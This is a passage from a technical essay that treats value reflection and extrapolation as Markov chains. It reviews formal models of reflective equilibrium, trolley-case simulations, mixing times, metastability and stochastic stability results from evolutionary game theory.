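Capping the number of principles, on the grounds that brains are finite, restores a stationary distribution, but not always a useful one. If *p* is 0.6 and the cap is a million, about 98% of the probability is on the ten highest numbers. Raising the cap to two million moves the distribution with it, so the modeller's choice of cap determines the answer.

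We also can't infer that the model is stable from the fact that people's values look fairly stable in practice. Kuntz warns against this kind of argument because a model can be unstable even when the thing it describes is stable, which is often a sign that the modeller made a poor choice.

### Arguments that people can't unhear

The strongest reason to doubt that reflection is ergodic is that people learn. Once someone has heard an argument, they can't return to never having heard it. If knowing it has a lasting effect, it is part of their value state, so they can't return to some earlier states and the chain is not irreducible. Forgetting would allow some returns, but it would be odd to rely on it when extrapolation is meant to find what someone would want if they knew more.

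However, a person's values can keep fluctuating after their information has stopped growing. Kuntz's version of the convergence theorem covers this case. A finite chain approaches the same distribution wherever it starts if it has only one closed class and that class is aperiodic. The chain may first pass through states that it later leaves for good, and these have probability zero in the long run.

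Suppose people have not yet heard an important argument against R and have a 2% chance of hearing it at each step. Until then, they follow the original matrix. Afterwards, their chance of leaving R at each step is 0.15 instead of 0.05. This chain has six states, because a person can hold each of the three views with or without knowing the argument. People spend fifty steps on average in the uninformed states and never return to them. Balancing the flows among the informed states gives probabilities of 1/2 for W, 1/3 for R and 1/6 for U, and the chain approaches these from every starting state.

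In this version, the original 30%, 60% and 10% describe only the views people tend to hold while they are missing something. Someone who studied them during that period might easily mistake those numbers for the long-run distribution. W is now ahead of R, so a choice based on the earlier distribution could favour the wrong view.

The same reasoning works with more arguments. With twenty, there are over three million combinations of view held and arguments heard. If people are sure to hear all twenty eventually, only the three states in which they have heard them all keep any probability. The order in which they heard the arguments then makes no difference in the long run, provided it has no lasting effect beyond what they know and which view they hold.

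That condition may well fail. In Carlsmith's example, a novel would turn an altruist into an egoist, who might then avoid any book that could reverse the change. Another altruist might refuse to open the novel. If both kinds of avoidance are permanent, there are two closed classes, and the long-run outcome again depends on the starting point and on luck. So the reply works only if people stay open to changing their minds and also run out of things to learn.

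The relevant arguments may also never run out. A person's combination of knowledge and values would then never repeat, and the full chain would have no stationary distribution. The values alone would still settle into stable proportions if new arguments mattered less and less, so that the probabilities of moving between W, R and U approached those of an ergodic chain.

But later arguments won't necessarily matter less. Suppose two intellectual fashions alternate, with people spending 60% of their time in W under one and 30% under the other, and each fashion lasts ten times as long as the one before. A person's overall share of time in W would keep swinging between about 57% and 33%, so extrapolation would have no long-run proportion to aim for.

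## What computer models of reflective equilibrium show

The transition probabilities in the running example were invented. Some philosophers have modelled reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of judgements and principles, with rules precise enough for a computer to follow, and these rules determine the odds of each outcome. In both of the main models, every simulated agent eventually stops changing its mind.

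### Scoring a set of views

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) represents a topic as a list of sentences and their negations, with fixed logical links between them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. They can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but they may overlook a less obvious contradiction, and they may have no view on some sentences. They also have a theory, a consistent set of principles from the same list. The theory's content is everything that follows from those principles. A value state in this model is the pair of commitments and theory.

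The achievement function gives each pair a score,

*Z* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1.

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Each commitment that contradicts the theory or doesn't follow from it adds 1 to the penalty, and each consequence of the theory on which the person has no view adds 0.3. The score is 1 minus the square of the average penalty per sentence, counting a sentence and its negation as one.

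Systematicity is higher for theories that have more content and fewer principles. A theory with *k* principles and *m* sentences in its content scores 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)², so any theory with a single principle scores 1. Faithfulness works like account but compares the person's present commitments with their original ones. The penalty is 1 for each original commitment they have dropped or reversed, and 0 for each new one.

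The person first keeps their commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest *Z*. Then they keep the theory fixed and adopt the commitments that give the highest *Z*. They repeat these steps until neither changes anything. The result is a full equilibrium if no other state has a higher *Z* and the commitments are exactly the theory's content.

### A trolley example

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to a well-known set of moral problems. The person starts with three verdicts:

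- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters killing five hostages.
- A bystander at a switch may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

A fourth sentence states the general principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the first and third verdicts and contradicts the second.

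Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. If the person adopts the principle as their theory, it contradicts one commitment (1 point) and adds one sentence they had no view on (0.3), so the formulas give an account score of 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so *Z* is about 0.942. If the person instead uses the three verdicts themselves as the theory, account rises to 0.994 but systematicity falls to 0.75, which gives a lower *Z* of 0.909.

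Next, the person revises their commitments. *Z* rises to 0.994 if they accept the principle and give up the verdict about the switch, but is only 0.966 if they keep that verdict alongside the principle. They therefore come to believe that the bystander must not divert the trolley. No further change raises *Z*, so the run stops at a full equilibrium.

The outcome depends on the weights. With 0.70 for account, 0.20 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness (weights Freivogel also uses in a robustness check), the three verdicts score higher as a first theory, at 0.946 to 0.926. The person then keeps their view about the switch, rejects the principle and stops at a score of 0.95. The state they reached under the first weights would score 0.994 under these weights too, but they could reach it only by changing their theory and their commitments at the same time.

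This is a small example of Carlsmith's complaint that facts do not determine how much weight a simple principle should get against a strong intuition. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method should fix the weights, or whether the weights should depend on the topic or be up to the person.

### Chance and the end of a run

Nothing in the trolley example is random, but when several theories or sets of commitments tie for the best score, the model picks one of them at random.

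One example in Beisbart and colleagues has two rival principles and five other sentences. The first principle implies three of the five and denies a fourth, and the second has the mirror-image pattern. The person starts by accepting all five sentences and neither principle. At the first step, two theories tie, each combining one of the principles with one leftover sentence. A random draw breaks the tie. Every later step is determined, and the person ends up with the principle they drew as their whole theory. If the draw is fair, each principle has a 50% chance, and both endpoints score about 0.992. If the person instead starts by denying the sentence that the first principle denies, the rivals don't tie and the first principle wins.

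Every run must stop, because the person changes their theory or commitments only when doing so raises *Z*, and *Z* can't keep rising when there are finitely many states. In the terms of the previous section, the endpoints are absorbing states. This depends on the rule that the person keeps their present theory or commitments when these tie for best. If they instead drew at random from the tied options, they might drift forever between equally good states.

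Faithfulness measures how well the current commitments match the original ones at each step, so two people with the same current commitments and theory may revise them differently if their original commitments differed. For the Markov property to hold, the state must therefore include the original commitments. Since these never change, people who started with different commitments stay in separate parts of the chain, even if they come to hold the same commitments and theory.

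### Many starts and fewer endpoints

Philosophers have objected since the 1970s that reflective equilibrium need not lead people to agree. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, for example, argue that it is too weak to justify a view if people can use it carefully and still reach very different views. Others worry that it would let people justify almost anything. Freivogel used the model to test these objections.

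The first experiment used 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and between five and eight arguments linking them. Freivogel gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 setups, and the program followed every branch that a tie could produce. In 13,621 setups, at least one branch reached a full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 (77%) reached exactly one, and the rest reached several from the same start. In 2,444 topics, each set of initial commitments led to exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those topics (27%) both sets led to the same one.

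So agreement was much less common between people with different starts than between different runs from one start. But the 77% covers only full equilibria. Freivogel excludes other outcomes on the grounds that nobody can blame the method for results that fall short of its own standard. That is fair in a debate about justification, but extrapolation concerns where a person's reflection would actually end, so runs that get stuck at a lower score matter too. Almost half the setups never reached a full equilibrium, and some of the 10,440 may have had other branches that stopped elsewhere.

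People can also reach views that are compatible but not identical. Two sets of commitments are compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. Freivogel paired every endpoint from one start with every endpoint from the other, which gave 7,368 pairs. Only 7% of these pairs came from compatible starts, but 31% had compatible endpoints. The endpoints were compatible in 83% of the pairs with compatible starts and 27% of the pairs with incompatible starts.

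Part of this increase is automatic, because a set of commitments that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with everything. Many of the random starting sets contradicted themselves, but a full equilibrium never does. Some of the increase therefore comes from individual sets becoming consistent rather than from different sets becoming more alike. Average similarity, measured by comparing the commitments sentence by sentence, rose more modestly, from 0.46 to 0.57.

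In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 topics and tried all 2,186 possible starts for each. In the median topic, 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, and the median number of different endpoints was 22. This counts against the idea that there might be as many outcomes as starting points. Some disagreement is still possible, because in all 30 topics every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and denied at another. The endpoints reached from a single start almost never varied that much (8 cases out of 30,879).

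The weights also affected the amount of convergence:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible pairs, before and after | Median endpoints per topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 32 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 55 |

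Freivogel credits systematicity with most of the convergence, because it limits the theories that people will consider. The first three rows support this, in that the number of endpoints falls as systematicity gets more weight. The evidence from pairs is weaker, because they reach the same endpoint slightly more often in the third row than in the second. The last row, where people hold much more firmly to their initial views, has far more endpoints.

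### Counting endpoints is not enough

These results don't give a probability distribution over endpoints. Freivogel follows every branch but counts only the distinct endpoints, so an endpoint that a run reaches 1% of the time counts as much as one it reaches 99% of the time.

Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compare this way of counting with another, in which each branch counts separately, and suggest that one could read the resulting shares as probabilities. Neither count gives the right probabilities in general. Suppose a run begins with a two-way tie. One option leads straight to endpoint X. The other leads to a four-way tie, in which three options lead to Y and one leads to Z. If all draws are fair, the results are as follows.

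| Endpoint | Share of endpoints | Share of branches | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Y | 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/8 |
| Z | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/8 |

X is the most likely outcome, but someone who counted branches would conclude it was Y. In principle, the program can easily correct this by multiplying the probabilities along each branch and adding up the products for each endpoint.

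The difference could be large in practice. Freivogel and Cacean tested four versions of the model on 576,000 setups. In two of them, people change their view on at most one sentence at a time, which seems more realistic than comparing every possible theory at each step. In one of these two versions, under some weights, runs split into about twenty branches on average but reached only a handful of endpoints. Piecemeal reflection also stopped short of the best possible score more often. In the original model, 76% of endpoints had that score, compared with 33% in the version that differed only in making one change at a time.

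### Meeting cases one at a time

In the model described so far, people can see the whole topic from the beginning. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, instead model people who consider cases one at a time, as philosophers often do with thought experiments. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYNY. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features that can differ from the central case for the principle to still apply.

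Only some cases come with an intuition that the person should accept or reject them. If there is no conflict between intuition and principle, the person classifies the case and moves on. If there is a conflict, they can ignore the intuition, change the central case, change the tolerance, or postpone the case. A postponed case loses its intuition, so the person follows the principle when they come back to it. Once they have accepted or rejected a case, they never reconsider it, and they can't change the principle in a way that would conflict with an earlier decision.

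The order in which someone considers cases can therefore permanently affect their principle and their verdicts. Suppose someone's central case is YYYY and their tolerance is 25%, so they accept cases that differ from it in at most one of the four features. They have an intuition that they should accept NNYY and no intuition about YYNN, and they prefer to resolve conflicts by changing their tolerance. If they consider NNYY first, they raise the tolerance to 50% and later accept YYNN as well. If they consider YYNN first, they reject it. They then can't raise the tolerance to accept NNYY, because they would also have to accept YYNN. They postpone NNYY, lose the intuition and reject it too, and their tolerance stays at 25%.

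Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who did not communicate, using cases with five features. Most people had a favourite way to resolve conflicts and used it between 90% and 100% of the time, while the others chose at random. The simulations also varied the starting tolerance, the order of cases and the share of cases that came with intuitions, from 2% to 100%. Each group could end up with between one shared equilibrium and ten different ones.

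| What the ten people had in common | Different equilibria at the end |
| --- | --- |
| Little, including different starting principles | Close to ten on average |
| The same starting principle | Fewer, but more as the number of intuitions grew |
| The same starting principle, habits, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases | Few, and sometimes only one |

Groups with different starting principles did badly even when they had other things in common. Their best average result was worse than the worst average for groups with the same starting principle. Among people with the same starting principle, those who preferred to change their tolerance converged most, partly because they had fewer changes to choose from. Those who preferred to change the central case did no better than people who chose at random unless about half the cases or more came with intuitions.

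More intuitions led to more disagreement in this model because each intuition is another chance for a conflict, and each conflict is a point where two people can diverge. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving intuitions a pattern, so that people were inclined to accept only cases with a certain feature. This helped people agree when at most about a tenth of the cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference above that.

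These results are less favourable to convergence than Freivogel's, but the two models measure different things. In Freivogel's model, people weigh whole theories against each other and prefer simple ones, so they tend towards the same few endpoints. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, people patch one principle as they go along and can't undo their patches. They could end up with any of 128 non-trivial principles, so ten people who differ even slightly in their choices can easily reach different ones.

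### Replies to the objection

Freivogel replies to the critics by accepting that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view. On this account, the method succeeds if it rules out most positions and brings the rest somewhat closer together. That may be enough for a theory of justification, since two people who disagree can both be reasonable. It helps less when someone must act on the result of a person's reflection, because they still have to choose between the endpoints or find a compromise.

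Another reply is that people should take disagreement into account. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, introduce a collection with two versions of this idea. Folke Tersman argues that if someone equally well placed to judge rejects one of your moral judgements, you shouldn't use it as a starting point for reflection. This would remove some of the differences between starting points but, as Tersman admits, it would leave people with fewer judgements to work from, which makes ties more likely. In a follow-up by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, people learn how others in their network have classified a case and can use that to break a tie between principle and intuition. Groups with more connections were more likely to converge on one principle.

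That result supports Yudkowsky's decision to have people grow up together in the extrapolation, at least if the goal is agreement. But people who copy earlier verdicts may only be agreeing with whoever went first, so the endpoint they share could still depend on chance.

A third paper in the collection, by Richard Lohse, uses a piecemeal version of the first model to study when people with different moral outlooks would come to share a conception of justice. They were more likely to share a conception when more of their outlooks implied it. People may therefore often agree on a particular question even if their full value states remain far apart.

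Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, respond to the related worry that people start from prejudiced intuitions. They argue that reflection should include background theories about when intuitions are reliable, and that these theories can lead people to reject some of their starting points. In the formal model, adding such theories would change the logical links that the simulation takes as given.

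### Reopening settled views

Both models, treated as Markov chains, give a distribution over endpoints that depends on where the person starts. Neither is ergodic, and everyone in them eventually stops changing views. This is mostly because of how the modellers set them up. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say they didn't let people reconsider settled cases because doing so might prevent them from reaching equilibrium, and they wanted to give convergence its best chance. Beisbart and colleagues fix the sentences and arguments in advance, so a person who has settled never meets anything new.

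*A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, a forum comment, says that philosophers generally use the term for a temporary state that new considerations may upset, while Yudkowsky and others use it for a final and stable one. The models' endpoints are stable only because there are no new considerations left.

Starting to reflect again from where they ended isn't enough to change people's views. In the trolley example, someone who took their final commitments as a new starting point would score a perfect 1 without changing anything. A new case may not change their view either. Suppose they meet a fifth case in which killing one to save five at first seems permissible, and we add that verdict to their original commitments. Under the first set of weights, the principle is still the best theory. Rejecting the new verdict scores 0.984 and keeping it scores 0.974, so they keep their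 settled view. New material changes where they end up only if it changes which states score best.

In the *Summary* chapter of their report, Freivogel and Cacean suggest that future versions of the search might move more like a random walk, or backtrack when they reach a dead end. Backtracking would help people leave poor endpoints but would not by itself keep them moving once they had found the best one.

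If new cases do keep reopening settled views, the process has the same form as the running example. There, the long-run distribution is the same wherever people start, and R is twice as likely as W only because arguments reopen R half as often. The computer models leave out such differences in how often arguments reopen each view.

If people reopened questions but stayed faithful to their original commitments, where they started would still have some effect on their long-run views. Someone who began with strong views about rights would be influenced by those views each time they reopened a question, so they could have a different long-run distribution from someone who began with strong views about welfare. For everyone to approach the same distribution, that influence would have to fade, or people would have to replace their original commitments with more recent ones.

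## How long reflection must run, and what happens as randomness shrinks

If new arguments can reopen every settled view, a reflector's probabilities can approach the same long-run distribution from any start. But the convergence theorem doesn't give the number of arguments this takes. A distribution that takes fifty arguments to approach is a very different target from one that takes fifty thousand. In models like the running example, the speed of convergence depends mostly on how rarely reflectors leave the views they hold most firmly.

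### Measuring the remaining distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states. To calculate it, add up the differences for the individual states, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

*d*(μ, π) = ½ Σ |μ(*x*) − π(*x*)|.

After one argument, someone who starts in W has probabilities of 0.90, 0 and 0.10 of being in W, R and U. The long-run probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The differences are 0.60, 0.60 and 0, so the distance is 0.60. When the distance is 0.01, using the long-run distribution in place of the true one changes the probability of any set of states by at most one percentage point.

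The mixing time is the number of steps until the distance to the stationary distribution is at most some threshold, whatever the starting state. Textbooks often use a threshold of 0.25, which is convenient for proofs but loose for anyone who has to act on the result.

| Start | Arguments until the distance is below 0.25 | Arguments until it is below 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W | 13 | 55 |
| R | 5 | 47 |
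| U | 2 | 38 |

Convergence is slowest from W, so the mixing time is 13 steps for the first threshold and 55 for the second. Starting from W, someone who hears one serious argument a week would need about a year to get within 0.01 of the long-run distribution. An undecided person starts furthest from that distribution, at a distance of 0.9 because U has only 10% of the long-run probability, but gets close to it soonest.

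### The second eigenvalue

Any gap between the present distribution and the long-run one is a combination of two patterns, and each argument shrinks each pattern by a constant factor. These factors are the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, apart from the eigenvalue 1 that belongs to the stationary distribution itself. In the running example they are the solutions of

λ² − 1.25λ + 0.30 = 0,

which are about 0.926 and 0.324.

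The pattern that shrinks by a factor of 0.324 with each argument is a surplus or shortage of undecided people, and about 1% of it is left after four arguments. The other pattern is a surplus in W with a shortage in R, or the reverse. It shrinks slowly because it can shrink only when people leave a settled view. Starting from W, the distance after *n* arguments soon comes very close to 0.674 × 0.926ⁿ, which halves about every nine arguments.

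The spectral gap is 1 minus the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues (some authors call this version the absolute spectral gap). Here the gap is 0.074, so the relaxation time, which is 1 divided by the gap, is about 13.5 steps. We ignore signs because a strong tendency to alternate also delays convergence. The banana-wanter who switches with probability 0.99 each day has an eigenvalue of −0.98 and therefore a relaxation time of 50 days.

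For a reversible chain, the relaxation time also limits the mixing time from both sides. If δ is the threshold and π_min is the smallest long-run probability of any state, the mixing time is at least

(relaxation time − 1) × ln(1/(2δ))

and, before rounding up to a whole step, at most

relaxation time × (½ ln(1/π_min) + ln(1/(2δ))).

With δ = 0.01, these formulas give a mixing time between 49 and 69 arguments, and the true figure is 55. In a model with thousands of states, bounds like these let the modeller estimate the mixing time without tracking every starting state separately.

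The stationary distribution doesn't determine how fast a chain converges. The chain in which people cycle from W to R to U and back to W has the same long-run shares of 30%, 60% and 10%, but its other eigenvalues are 0.80 and 0.75. Its relaxation time is 5 steps, and it gets within 0.01 of the stationary distribution from every start after 27 arguments. Faster convergence isn't evidence of better reasoning, because here it comes from people cycling through the same three states.

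Reflection on many questions takes longer. Suppose a person has views on 100 independent questions, each following the running example, and each argument bears on one question chosen at random. The relaxation time is then about 1,350 arguments, or 26 years at one a week. Even if the distance on each question is only 0.01, the distance for the full set of views could be as large as about 0.63.

### Reflection that stops at a random time

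People rarely decide in advance how many arguments they will hear. They run out of time, lose interest or die. *Markov Stochastic Choice* (Valkanova 2024) models this kind of unplanned stopping, though for choices between items such as snacks on a shelf. A shopper compares one item with another and moves to the other with some probability. In each period, the shopper stops with probability α and takes the item they considered last.

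We can use the same formula for a reflector who has a probability α of stopping before each argument. If μ is the starting distribution, the distribution of the state in which they stop is

ρ = Σ α(1 − α)ⁿ μ*P*ⁿ, summed over *n* = 0, 1, 2, ….

Each term is the probability of stopping after exactly *n* arguments, multiplied by the distribution at that point. Valkanova proves that ρ approaches the stationary distribution as α approaches zero, provided the chain is ergodic.

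| Chance of stopping before each argument | Average number of arguments heard | Ends in R after starting in W | Ends in R after starting in R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 21% | 82% |
| 1% | 99 | 52% | 64% |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 60% | 60% |

The second row is surprising, given that 55 arguments are enough to get within one percentage point. If everyone who started in W heard exactly 99 arguments, almost exactly 60% of them would be in R. When the number varies randomly around the same average, only 52% are, because about 12% of people stop before their thirteenth argument and most of them are still in W. The starting point can therefore still matter even when the average length of reflection is well above the mixing time.

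Valkanova also asks when the layout of a shelf affects choices. Shoppers mostly compare items that are near each other, so they compare two items less often once those items are moved apart. If the process is reversible, rearranging the shelf doesn't change unhurried choices, provided that shoppers can still reach the same items. If it isn't reversible, some rearrangements do change them.

Control over which questions come up affects reflection as a shop's layout affects shoppers. Suppose the organiser of a discussion brings up the case for and against W half as often, which halves the probabilities of moving from W to U and from U to W. The long-run distribution is still 30%, 60% and 10%, because the running example is reversible, but the relaxation time rises from 13.5 steps to 20. Among people who start in W and have a 10% chance of stopping before each argument, the share who end in R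 falls from 21% to 15%. So an organiser who can't affect the long-run distribution may still affect where people stop. In the cyclic chain, halving the probability of moving from W to R does change the long-run distribution, to 46% W, 46% R and 8% U.

### Long stays and rare changes

Now suppose people hold their views much more firmly, so that an argument unsettles someone in W with probability 0.002 and someone in R with probability 0.001. Undecided people behave as before. Balancing the flows gives a long-run split of about 33% in W and 67% in R, with 0.2% undecided.

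Half of the people who leave W become undecided and then return to it, so the chance of moving from W to R is about 0.001 per argument. The chance of moving from R to W is about 0.0005. The slow pattern shrinks with each argument by a fraction equal to the sum of these chances, 0.0015, so the relaxation time is about 667 arguments. Starting from W, it takes about 2,800 arguments to get within 0.01 of the stationary distribution, or 54 years at one argument a week.

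| Arguments heard | In R after starting in W | In R after starting in U | In R after starting in R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 100 | 9% | 52% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 63% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Physicists and mathematicians call this behaviour metastability. A process quickly settles into one part of its state space, stays there so long that it seems to have finished, and then moves to another part. For example, a group that starts undecided is split evenly between W and R after ten arguments and appears stable, but over the next few thousand arguments the split moves to 33% and 67%.

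A single group of states that people seldom leave is enough to cause this, however quickly they move elsewhere. If a group of states in a reversible chain has at most half of the long-run probability, and Φ is the long-run chance that someone in the group leaves it at the next step, then the relaxation time is at least 1/(2Φ). For W, Φ is 0.002, so we know without calculating any eigenvalues that the relaxation time is at least 250 steps. The same bound would apply if W were a small ideological community in a model with thousands of value states.

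What a person values during one of these long stays needs its own description. A quasi-stationary distribution ν is one that stays the same from step to step among the reflectors for whom the process has not yet ended. If *Q* contains the probabilities of moving between states without ending, then

ν*Q* = *r*ν,

where *r* is the chance that the process continues for another step. The modeller decides what counts as an ending. If it means reaching R, then someone who starts in W soon approaches a quasi-stationary distribution with 99.7% on W and 0.3% on U, and has about a 0.1% chance of reaching R at each argument.

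Quasi-stationary distributions are also useful when reflection may end before it mixes. If everyone has the same chance of stopping at each step, the distribution among those still reflecting approaches the running example's 30% W, 60% R and 10% U. The limit changes if some views make people more likely to stop. Suppose that before each argument, people in R have a 5% chance of deciding that the matter is closed, while nobody in W or U ever stops. The distribution among those still reflecting then approaches 44% W, 45% R and 11% U.

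But everyone who has stopped is in R, and eventually everyone stops. A survey would find people who were still thinking about the question split about evenly between W and R. It would find unanimous support for R among those who had stopped, but only because people in R are the only ones who stop.

### Letting the randomness shrink

In the metastable example, people follow a deterministic rule with two fixed points, apart from rare departures. One might hope to use those departures to decide which fixed point matters, by adding a little randomness, finding the unique long-run distribution, and seeing where its probability goes as the randomness shrinks to zero.

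Game theorists developed this method to choose between equilibria. In *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Foster and Young (1990) studied natural selection, where a strategy is called evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants can't displace it. They argued that this standard notion doesn't capture long-run stability when random effects continue indefinitely. They defined stability for such systems and showed that it differs both from evolutionary stability and from being an attractor.

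In a finite chain, a state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not fall to zero as the randomness does. Suppose rare events happen with probability ε per step. One such event is enough to make someone leave R, but leaving W takes two independent events in the same step, so the probability of leaving is ε for R and ε² for W.

| ε | Long-run share in W | Average stay in W, in steps | Relaxation time, in steps |
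| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 88% | 100 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

W's share approaches 100% as ε shrinks, so only W is stochastically stable. When ε is exactly zero, however, the rule has no randomness and both views are absorbing.

The relaxation time is much shorter than the average stay in W because people who have not yet reached W only need to leave R, which takes 100 steps on average when ε is 0.01. The relaxation time still grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the selection becomes slower as it becomes sharper. At ε = 0.01, someone who starts in R and has a 1% chance of stopping before each argument ends in R about 67% of the time, even though R has 1% of the long-run probability.

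*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) gives a way to find the stochastically stable states when there are many candidates. Players choose their moves after sampling what others did in the past, and in many games they settle into a convention. Occasional mistakes then switch society from one convention to another. The method compares conventions by finding the path of least resistance from each one to every other. In the running example, the resistance of a switch is the power of ε in its probability, which is 1 from R to W and 2 from W to R. The convention that society can reach from all the others with the lowest total resistance keeps its probability as the chance of a mistake goes to zero.

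Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, study a finite population in which successful strategies spread and mutations never stop. They find that the mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria that survive in the long run.

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, illustrate these results with a game in which each member of a population uses one of two strategies against all the others. Two people who both use strategy 1 get 8 each, and two who both use strategy 2 get 6 each. If they differ, the one using strategy 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. In each period, everyone uses the strategy that would have been best against the others' last choices, except that each person has a probability ε of using the other strategy instead.

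Strategy 2 is the better reply once more than 40% of the others use it. In a population of 100 where everyone uses strategy 1, it takes 40 simultaneous deviations to switch the population to strategy 2, and 61 to switch it back. As ε shrinks, all the long-run probability goes to everyone using strategy 2 because that equilibrium is harder to upset, even though they would all be better off using strategy 1.

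The wait can also be extremely long. If ε is 1% and all 100 people start with strategy 1, the first switch takes about 10⁵² periods on average, because at least 40 people must deviate in the same period. A prediction about the limit is therefore of very little use for predicting what such a population will do in any period that matters to it.

Waits can be much shorter if people respond mainly to their neighbours, because a small cluster can change first and the change can then spread. Sandholm surveys three kinds of model whose predictions do not depend on history, and argues that only those with local interaction are credible. In shared reflection, who talks to whom could therefore matter as much as the arguments. A large group in which everyone responds to the overall majority could keep its starting view longer than any extrapolation could sensibly run.

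### Which departures become rare fastest

So far the rare events have had the same probability ε whichever view a person holds. Bergin and Lipman drop this assumption. Suppose the events that unsettle people in R happen with probability ε³ instead of ε, while those that unsettle people in W are unchanged. Then leaving R, which takes one event, has probability ε³, and leaving W, which takes two, still has probability ε². Leaving R is now less likely than leaving W, even though it takes fewer events. At ε = 0.01, R has 99% of the long-run probability, and its share approaches 100% as ε shrinks.

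They give a similar reversal for the game. Suppose the mutation rate stays at ε where strategy 2 is the better reply but falls to ε^a where strategy 1 is the better reply. In a population of 100, the probability of leaving strategy 1 is then of order ε^(40a), compared with ε^61 for leaving strategy 2. If a is above 61/40, or 1.525, the long-run probability concentrates on strategy 1 instead. For large populations the threshold approaches 1.5.

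Bergin and Lipman prove that this holds quite generally. For any finite Markov process and almost any account of how mutations affect it, one can choose small mutation rates that bring the long-run distribution as close as one likes to any stationary distribution of the process without mutations. These rates may differ between states. The method therefore can't favor one stationary distribution over another without a restriction on how the rates vary.

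In the computer models of reflective equilibrium, every run stops at an endpoint. Giving people a tiny chance of reopening their settled views could produce a single long-run distribution over those endpoints. But a modeller could obtain any mixture of endpoints by choosing how quickly the chance of reopening each view shrinks. The mixture would then reflect assumptions about how people come to doubt each view, which the rules for adjusting judgements and principles would not supply.

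One reply is that the rates must differ extremely to change which states survive. Bergin and Lipman accept that the same states survive in the limit if the rates are fixed multiples of one another and the chance of each move is a polynomial in the mutation rate. In the running example, suppose the rare events are three times as common for people in W. Leaving W then has probability 9ε², while leaving R has probability ε. W's long-run share at ε = 0.01 falls from 99% to 92%, but it still approaches 100% as ε shrinks. The original selection results therefore still hold if departures from every view become rare at the same rate.

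That makes the limit more robust than any actual distribution. If leaving W has probability ε and leaving R has probability 2ε, W gets two-thirds of the long-run probability. Swapping these two probabilities gives R two-thirds. Both views survive in the limit either way, so the theorem about which states survive doesn't determine their proportions. Real reflection also has some fixed amount of randomness, and at that level a factor of two or three can matter a good deal.

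Another reply is to explain why people make mistakes and derive the mistake rates from the explanation. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, suppose that people can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, which requires effort. People then take more care where they would lose more from a mistake. This makes mistakes rarer in the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose strategy is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy, and so restores the original selection. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result arises because players focus on the losses from a mistake when choosing their mistake rates, not because taking care requires effort.

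Bergin and Lipman's example shows why that focus is important. If everyone uses strategy 1, they all get 8, the highest payoff in the game. It seems natural that they would experiment less than people who get 6 from strategy 2, which favours strategy 1. But someone who deviates from strategy 1 loses only 4, while someone who deviates from strategy 2 loses 6. If people guard against losses, they will deviate from strategy 2 less often, which favours strategy 2. Both accounts of human behaviour are plausible, and they can select opposite outcomes.

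In Ille's model, too, errors depend on the loss they cause, as does the number of past actions that people sample. The original predictions still hold if the payoffs have a certain symmetry or if only relative losses matter. Otherwise, the model may select a different state.

These replies are harder to apply to values than to games. A game's payoffs stay the same whatever the players believe, but someone reflecting on their values judges the loss from changing their view partly by the view they already hold. If people in W think that abandoning welfare would be a catastrophe, and people in R think that abandoning rights would only be regrettable, then people in W will guard against doubt more carefully than people in R. W would then gain long-run probability because its holders fear losing it, whether or not that fear is justified.

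Experience could have a similar effect. Bergin and Lipman describe a result by the economist Lawrence Blume in which the mutation rate for a state falls quickly with the number of times the system has visited it. States the system happens to visit often early on become much harder to leave, and several long-run outcomes are again possible. If people question a view less the longer they have lived with it, the view they happened to reach first could keep its advantage no matter how many arguments they hear later.

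## What chains of repeated learning converge to

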